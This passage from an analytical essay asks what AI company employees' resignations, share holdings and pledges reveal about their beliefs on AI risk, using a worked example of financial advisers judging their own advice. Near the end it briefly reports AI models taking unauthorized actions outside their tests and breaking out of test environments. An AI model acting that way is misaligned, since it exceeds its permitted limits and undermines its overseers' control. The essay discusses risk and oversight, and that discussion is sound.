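For any two sincere groups, the last part is 90% ÷ 90%, or 1, so the odds between them stay the same. There were 5 advisers with bent beliefs and 5 in independent error for every 2 who gave sound advice, and the same proportions hold among those who follow their own advice. Only the group that knows better shrinks relative to the rest. Even if private conduct could expose every liar, only 200 of the remaining 1,200 advisers, or one in six, would be giving sound advice.

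On the other hand, of the 760 advisers who don't follow their own advice, 640 (84%) know that it is bad. An adviser's private account can therefore be strong evidence that her advice is bad, but only weak evidence that it is good.

The argument about personal stakes would change these results a little. Suppose that having their own money at risk leads a third of the mistaken advisers to investigate further and discover their mistake, so that only 60% of those with bent beliefs or independent errors still invest as they recommend. The chance that an adviser who follows her own advice is right then rises to 19%. If personal stakes led nearly everyone to investigate and find the truth, private conduct would be strong evidence of sound advice. People who disagree about what private conduct proves largely disagree about how often personal stakes have this effect.

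### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Learning that an adviser's belief came before the pay makes it less likely that the pay distorted it. In the example, that chance falls from 36% to 20%. But the most likely explanation is now an error unrelated to pay, at 52%. Mistaken and sound beliefs are equally likely to have come before the pay, and there were more mistaken ones to begin with. A client who is satisfied that commissions did not influence her adviser's belief should still think it is probably wrong.

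This evidence is weaker where nearly everyone owns such funds, as in Canada. If early ownership is equally likely under every explanation, it gives us no reason to prefer one over another. Even where it shows that the adviser sincerely believes her advice, her employer may have hired her because she held that belief.

To check whether an adviser's mistaken belief comes from her pay or from an independent error, she could rate funds from their costs and records with the names and commissions hidden. If she simply overrates past returns, she should make the same mistake without knowing which funds pay her. If her pay has biased her judgment of particular funds, her ratings should change when she can't identify them. The test would be less useful for checking whether pay explains a general faith in active management, because she could still recognize an index fund by its low cost.

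Neither kind of evidence helps to distinguish error from sound advice, so someone has to examine the advice itself. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a reviewer with no stake in the answer approves 80% of sound advice and 10% of unsound advice, whatever the adviser's motives. Of the original 2,000 advisers, the reviewer would approve 160 whose advice is sound and 180 whose advice isn't. A single approval would therefore raise the chance that an adviser is right from 10% to 47%, while knowing how she invests her own money raises it only to 15%. For the 687 advisers who passed both of the other tests, approval would raise the chance from 21% to 68%.

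The reviewer has to be independent for this to work. If the firm asks a colleague who shares the adviser's beliefs and approves 60% of unsound advice, an approved adviser has only a 13% chance of being right. Asking several such colleagues would help little, since they would tend to approve the same mistakes.

When no good reviewer is available, a client can ask the adviser what evidence would change her mind, then watch what she does if that evidence appears. Rush named noises as a warning sign for the Titan and carried on when they came. That is a reason to doubt his judgment, even though he was willing to dive himself. But it doesn't prove that money was the cause, because an unpaid enthusiast might also have explained the noises away.

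## AI company employees: what their personal choices show

Employees of AI companies also have to judge the product that earns them their living. Some say publicly how dangerous advanced AI could become and whether their employer is handling it responsibly. Few outsiders have worked with the newest systems, so they find these judgments hard to check, and many look instead at what the employees do with their own careers and money.

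A great many people did so after September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He accused both companies of racing toward AI that can improve itself and of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI behave as intended), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

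### What people infer from the conduct

Many readers could not believe that researchers thought AI might kill everyone and still went on building it. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists their other explanations, including a campaign for regulation, self-promotion and an attempt to raise share prices. Some reasoned that anyone who really believed it would turn to sabotage "instead of posting on Twitter". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a wider public asking why companies are racing toward a technology that "its own builders believe could destroy us".

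Defenders of AI companies sometimes argue that the danger must be small, because the people who run the companies have families and would die along with everyone else, so they would hardly go ahead unless they expected it to turn out well. Doubters who infer that the staff are lying about their fear rely on the same assumption, that people don't build what they think may kill them.

Other people take the fear as a sign of honesty. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees Coxon's exit and Hubinger's reply as two responses to the same trap, in which nobody can stop alone without giving the lead to someone less worried. She credits Hubinger with speaking "honestly rather than pretending the problem is handled". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also vouched for his former colleagues,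 writing "This is not a marketing stunt" and adding that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge gives a more cynical reason for companies to keep worried staff: "it's good business to be seen caring about not killing everyone."

These arguments conflate an employee's judgment of how dangerous the technology is with her judgment of whether her company should build it anyway. An employee who calls AI deadly doesn't obviously gain by it, and may lower the value of her shares. But if she concludes that a careful company should build it before a careless one does, she can keep both her job and her shares. Coxon described that conclusion as the prevailing theory at Anthropic, where he said staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

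So an employee may be completely honest about the danger while her pay influences her view that building AI is justified. She relies on that view to justify her work, as an adviser relies on a belief in active management.

### Shares that come with the job

Employees of AI companies receive shares from their employer as part of their pay, so owning those shares is no stronger evidence of what they believe than accepting a salary. An adviser who owns an expensive fund, by contrast, has chosen it and paid for it. The fund company staff whose retirement plans offered mainly their employer's funds had more choice than AI company employees do, and even their holdings were weak evidence of belief.

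Anthropic's stock began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offering price of $83 that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages about $44 million each. If the total includes the seven cofounders, whose stakes were worth about $140 billion at the offering price, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. Recent recruits probably have much less. OpenAI was preparing its own listing in September, at a reported value of more than $1 trillion, but Nolan writes that its timetable had slipped toward 2027.

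For now, we can learn almost nothing from the fact that Anthropic's employees have kept most of their shares, because they can't sell them. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% on the first day of trading. Most holders must then wait up to 180 days, or until the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027 if that comes sooner. The cofounders must wait up to a year for some of their shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and those sellers may not have been employees.

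Even when employees are free to sell, their choices will reveal little about how dangerous they think AI is. An employee whose salary and savings depend on one company has good reason to sell some shares, whatever she thinks of its products. Expecting human extinction gives her no special reason to sell, because cash would become worthless too. The share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn if people survive. If she thinks that, in that case, her shares will grow faster than anything else she could buy, she should keep them whether she puts the chance of extinction at 10% or 50%.

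Conduct is more informative when it costs the person money. It runs with pay if it earns them more and against pay if it earns them less. The table sorts the main kinds of conduct, though the last column is a judgment.

| Conduct | Relation to pay | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Joining or staying | With | Little, since fearful and confident people both do it |
| Keeping shares during a lock-up | With, and mostly not a choice | Nothing |
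| Selling shares when free to | Neither | Little, since spreading risk is sensible for anyone |
| Giving shares away | Against personal wealth, though the gift grows with the share price | Generosity |
| Warning of extinction while staying | Disputed, probably against | Sincerity about the danger |
| Resigning once shares have vested | Against future pay | Some sincerity |
| Resigning and giving up shares | Strongly against | Much more sincerity |
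| Saving less, or not having children | Neither | Ambiguous |

Retirement savings are hard to interpret as evidence of what employees believe, though they seem a better test than shares because employers have little stake in them. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which gives someone roughly as much reason to save less as a 1% yearly fee would, and most people with such a fee go on saving. An employee who did stop saving might expect the world to end, expect AI to make everyone rich, or already own $17 million in shares. Decisions about having children are even harder to interpret, because people make them for reasons that have little to do with forecasts.

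### Giving the shares away

Anthropic's employees have also promised to give away a good part of their wealth. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that about half of them take part in a share-donation program, and cites an estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion. The company matches longer-serving employees' pledges three to one and newer employees' pledges one to one. The seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

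This is good evidence that many of the staff want more than personal wealth. They may also have wanted more before they became wealthy. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, retells cofounder Jared Kaplan's story of sharing a car with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, when both were doctoral students. They spent the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

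However, the share price can still influence the judgment of an employee who gives her shares away. Suppose a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares at $87.64, the closing price on November 23. She gives up $87,640, and with the company's match her chosen charities will get 4,000 shares, worth about $350,000. If the price doubles, they get another $350,000. She no longer profits from the shares herself, but if she cares about those charities, she has a reason to care about the price of four times as many shares. An employee who hopes to save lives with this money has an unselfish reason to believe that the company should grow, which is easier to accept without suspicion than a selfish one.

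The founders' promise is also weaker than it sounds. The pledges are not legally binding, and the company's prospectus calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Even if the founders keep them in full, they will have about $28 billion left at the offering price, an average of $4 billion each.

### What Coxon and Kokotajlo gave up

Employees who resign over safety give up pay, but how much depends on when they leave. Employees usually earn their shares gradually, and a share vests once they can keep it after leaving. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. She contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

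Mills does not say how much Coxon forfeited. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, so he did not give up everything he had earned in the industry. But he could have collected his first Anthropic shares by working two more months, and someone only pretending to be afraid could easily have waited. Stanciuc also reports that Coxon was leaving the industry, which would rule out a better offer from a rival as his reason.

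Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar choice in 2024 with shares that had already vested. He left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an exit agreement that barred him from criticizing the company. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares. This does not weaken the evidence, because he expected to lose the shares when he decided.

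The Daily Wire reads Coxon's conduct less kindly, finding it odd that a new employee would become a whistleblower within months and describing his exit as "flamboyant" and "splashy". It also calls him entry-level, which leaves out the similar work he did at OpenAI for most of three years. But its point about publicity is fair. The Canadian advisers' accounts were useful evidence partly because clients could not see them, whereas Coxon resigned publicly. His posts had 169 million views by September 13, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Fame can be worth more than shares to some people, although he could not have counted on that much of it.

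Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Someone seeking attention would have been tempted to leave this out, so it is more likely that he was reporting what he believed. It also limits what we can learn about Anthropic from his resignation, since he was making a prediction rather than exposing misconduct.

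A person who gives up a fortune for a belief can be as wrong as someone who is paid to hold it. Coxon and Kokotajlo had information that outsiders lack, and their resignations are a reason to take their accounts of it seriously, but giving up money didn't give them any more information. An employee who saw the same results and thought the danger was small would have no reason to resign, so the people who leave over safety will nearly always be the more frightened ones. Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements from leading AI companies since 2023. These show that the worry recurs, but we can't estimate the danger by counting them.

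### Hubinger's decision to stay

Hubinger's position is harder to interpret than Coxon's. He said publicly that AI may well kill everyone and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and he continued to work there afterwards.

One explanation is that Hubinger doesn't really believe the number. People who say this usually have in mind something like the owner of an unsafe ship, who wouldn't sail on it if he thought it would sink. But the owner can save himself by staying ashore, whereas if AI kills everyone, it will kill former employees too. Resigning would protect Hubinger only as far as it reduced the risk to everyone.

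Suppose he thinks that his own decision to stay or leave changes the chance of extinction by one in a million, in one direction or the other. This figure is invented, and may be too high. If he values his life at $10 million, then the effect on his own survival is worth

$10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $10

which is nothing beside a senior salary and shares. So it would not be strange for a selfish person who sincerely feared extinction to stay for the money. Nor does the fact that AI leaders would die with everyone else show that they have judged the danger carefully, since a single employee's fear of death gives them almost no reason to act on what they find. A chief executive has more influence, and so more reason to care, but may also believe that a rival would build the same thing a few months later.

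An unselfish person would count everyone's lives. With about eight billion people in the world, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is equivalent to 8,000 deaths, which outweighs any salary. Hubinger's choice would then depend on whether his work makes extinction less likely or more likely. He might lower the danger by finding ways to control AI that nobody else would have found, or raise it if his presence makes the company look safer than it is and helps it attract staff and customers, as The Algorithmic Bridge suggests. He could believe in a danger above 10% and stay with a clear conscience if he thought his work lowered it more than his presence raised it.

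Nobody has measured either effect, so his pay could easily influence his view. To keep his job, he only needs to believe that his own work helps a little more than it hurts. That may be true, and it is easier and more comfortable to believe than that AI is harmless.

The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports a clarification that he considers today's models low risk but fears future AI that repeatedly improves itself. This view is coherent and explains why he does not demand that Anthropic withdraw its current products. It is also convenient for an employee of a company that sells them. As with an adviser's belief in an active fund, that convenience is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't suggest the view is false.

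The chief executive's case raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to paddo, Amodei said he agreed with most of Coxon's message, but also set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. The two sides seem to disagree about one important fact, what would happen if Anthropic stopped, although paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the facts. The case for staying in the race is much stronger if rivals would carry on regardless and take fewer precautions than if a leading company's withdrawal would lead governments to restrain the others. Amodei's shares are also worth more if rivals would carry on.

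Hubinger seems to believe what he said about the danger. He had little to gain by saying it, and Coxon, who had left the company, said that people there expressed the same fear in private. Hubinger's decision to stay is not evidence that he doubts the danger. But it doesn't show that he is right to think he does more good inside the company than he would outside it, because his pay gives him a reason to think so.

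### Replies on the employees' behalf

Many researchers feared advanced AI long before AI companies offered them shares. Goedecke points out that people have been writing about the danger since the mid-2000s, when there was hardly an AI industry to promote. He traces much of the concern to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. This history is strong evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the fear to sell their products.

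An employee's early fear of AI is only weak evidence that pay did not influence her decision to build it. People who shared that fear drew opposite conclusions from it, and some, like Yudkowsky, oppose building such systems. AI companies could hire only from among those who were willing to build. An employee has a good defense against the charge that company shares changed her mind if she argued years ago that careful people should develop AI first, but not if she argued only that AI was dangerous. Either way, the company may have selected her for a view she already held.

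Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, offers a different reason to doubt that money calms people's fears. Speaking for himself and not the company, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as Nolan reports. Senior employees generally own more shares, so if wealth made people complacent, they should be the least worried. But they may be more concerned because they joined when the company attracted mainly people who were already afraid, or because they have seen results that junior colleagues have not. Marks was also giving an impression rather than survey results.

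Some people who stay also act against their own interests. Admitting that a company has no plan for controlling its future products is an unusual way to prepare for a stock market listing. The admission could be marketing, since a technology powerful enough to end the world must also be powerful enough to make money. If so, the executives who speak for the company should play up the danger in public and shrug it off among themselves, but Coxon reports the opposite. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed AI researchers off the record, found that they were gloomy in private too. According to Qureshi, almost all of them said they had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old, because so few jobs would be left.

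Other gestures require less sacrifice than they seem to. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by Nolan's count, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the development of automated AI research. The signers included Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Fortune. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that chief executives also called for a slowdown in September. If every company slowed together, each would lose some growth but none would lose its place to a rival. Signing shows that the employees would accept a slower industry, but not that they would give up their own company's lead.

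Critics have incentives too. Commentators attract readers both by predicting disaster and by mocking people who predict it. Groups that campaign about the dangers of AI raise money more easily when people are frightened. Charities hoping for a share of Anthropic's billions have reason to think well of the company, and Pollard describes how closely they are watching its newly rich staff. A researcher who resigned publicly would be embarrassed to decide a year later that the danger was exaggerated.

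These incentives are usually smaller than the one an Anthropic employee gets from owning shares, and they favor different conclusions, so outsiders are less likely to share a bias. But critics still have incentives. If we discount what employees say because they gain from it, we can't accept what critics say simply because they don't work for an AI company.

### Where the comparison with advisers weakens

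Economists could show that the Canadian advisers' beliefs were costly because they could use index funds as a benchmark. Judgments about superintelligence have no such benchmark. Nobody has built a superintelligence, let alone enough of them to compare outcomes, and there is no ordinary alternative whose results would show what a better judgment would have been.

Waiting to see what happens would not settle the matter either. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and we think that they are equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the ten years, the first forecaster expected this with 90% probability and the second with 99%. Our confidence in the first should then fall from 50% only to

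0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

and if humanity does not survive, nobody will be around to update. An adviser can at least look up what happened to other people's funds.

Economists could establish that the advisers' advice was poor before asking why sincere people gave it, but we don't know that the AI employees' judgment is poor. Their pay gives them a motive to believe that building AI is justified, but the evidence might also support that belief. Critics who call it self-deception are assuming that the belief is wrong, which is the question in dispute.

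Because AI researchers would share in any harm to the public, the most useful test of advisers' sincerity also can't be applied to them. An adviser who privately doubted active funds could keep her own savings in an index fund. A worried AI researcher can't protect herself in a similar way, so she has no comparable private choice that would reveal her true opinion.

But this also makes it harder to accuse AI employees of treating outsiders worse than themselves, because they would suffer the same harm as everyone else if they were wrong. Outsiders don't share equally in the profit, though. An employee with $17 million in shares might accept a gamble that a stranger with no shares would refuse, even if the two agreed about the odds. Their disagreement would then be about who should be allowed to take the risk. Coxon raised this objection too, and Stanciuc reports his view that private companies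 should not make such decisions alone.

### Evidence that would tell more

After Coxon's resignation, the AI investor and writer Azeem Azhar proposed a test unrelated to anyone's career. He said that if Anthropic was intellectually honest, the danger should appear in its share prospectus, and called this "the best test" of whether the company seriously believed in it, according to SiliconANGLE. A false statement in a prospectus carries greater legal risk than one in a social media post. But lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect a company from lawsuits, so including this one would show little about what anybody believed. Leaving it out would show more, because senior staff had already described it in public.

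A better way to test employees' judgment is to have them make predictions that can soon be checked, such as how often new models will break out of test environments or whether a particular safeguard will survive an attack. Outsiders with the same information could predict the same things. If employees consistently expected fewer problems than occurred, and outsiders did not, that would be evidence that the job was distorting their judgment. If employees did better than outsiders, people would have some reason to trust them on questions that no one can check yet, though skill at forecasting next year's failures may not carry over to superintelligence.

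Researchers can also use surveys to compare people with different amounts at stake. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts found that the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from advances in AI. Nolan notes that the figure rose to 10% when respondents were asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only the next decade, but it is not drastically different from those of the rest of his field. That makes it less likely that his employer's culture produced it.

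AI employees are already known to be worried, so it would be more useful to ask them anonymously whether their company should be building what it builds, and to ask again after they have sold their shares. Many of Anthropic's employees will be free to sell in the spring of 2027. If their answers changed after they sold, that would suggest the shares had influenced them. Unchanged answers would prove less, because people in the laboratory experiments who had taken a bonus for bad advice often kept to that advice after the bonus was gone.

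Companies could also state in advance what would make them stop. After models at Anthropic and OpenAI took unauthorized actions outside their tests in 2026, both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. OpenAI then began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, according to Nolan. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the investigation found and what the company had previously said it would need to find. Without a published threshold, the people who want to continue also decide what justifies continuing. The operator of the Titan submersible had named a warning sign but carried on when he heard it, so someone outside the company would also need the power to enforce the threshold.

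Finally, independent researchers could examine the evidence employees rely on when they decide it is safe to continue. These researchers would need the company's test results and access to its models, and they could not own shares in the company or be hoping for a donation. They could review safety arguments without knowing which company had written them, much as an adviser could rate funds with the names and commissions hidden. If they approved the arguments as often as the company's own staff did, the staff's financial stake would matter much less.
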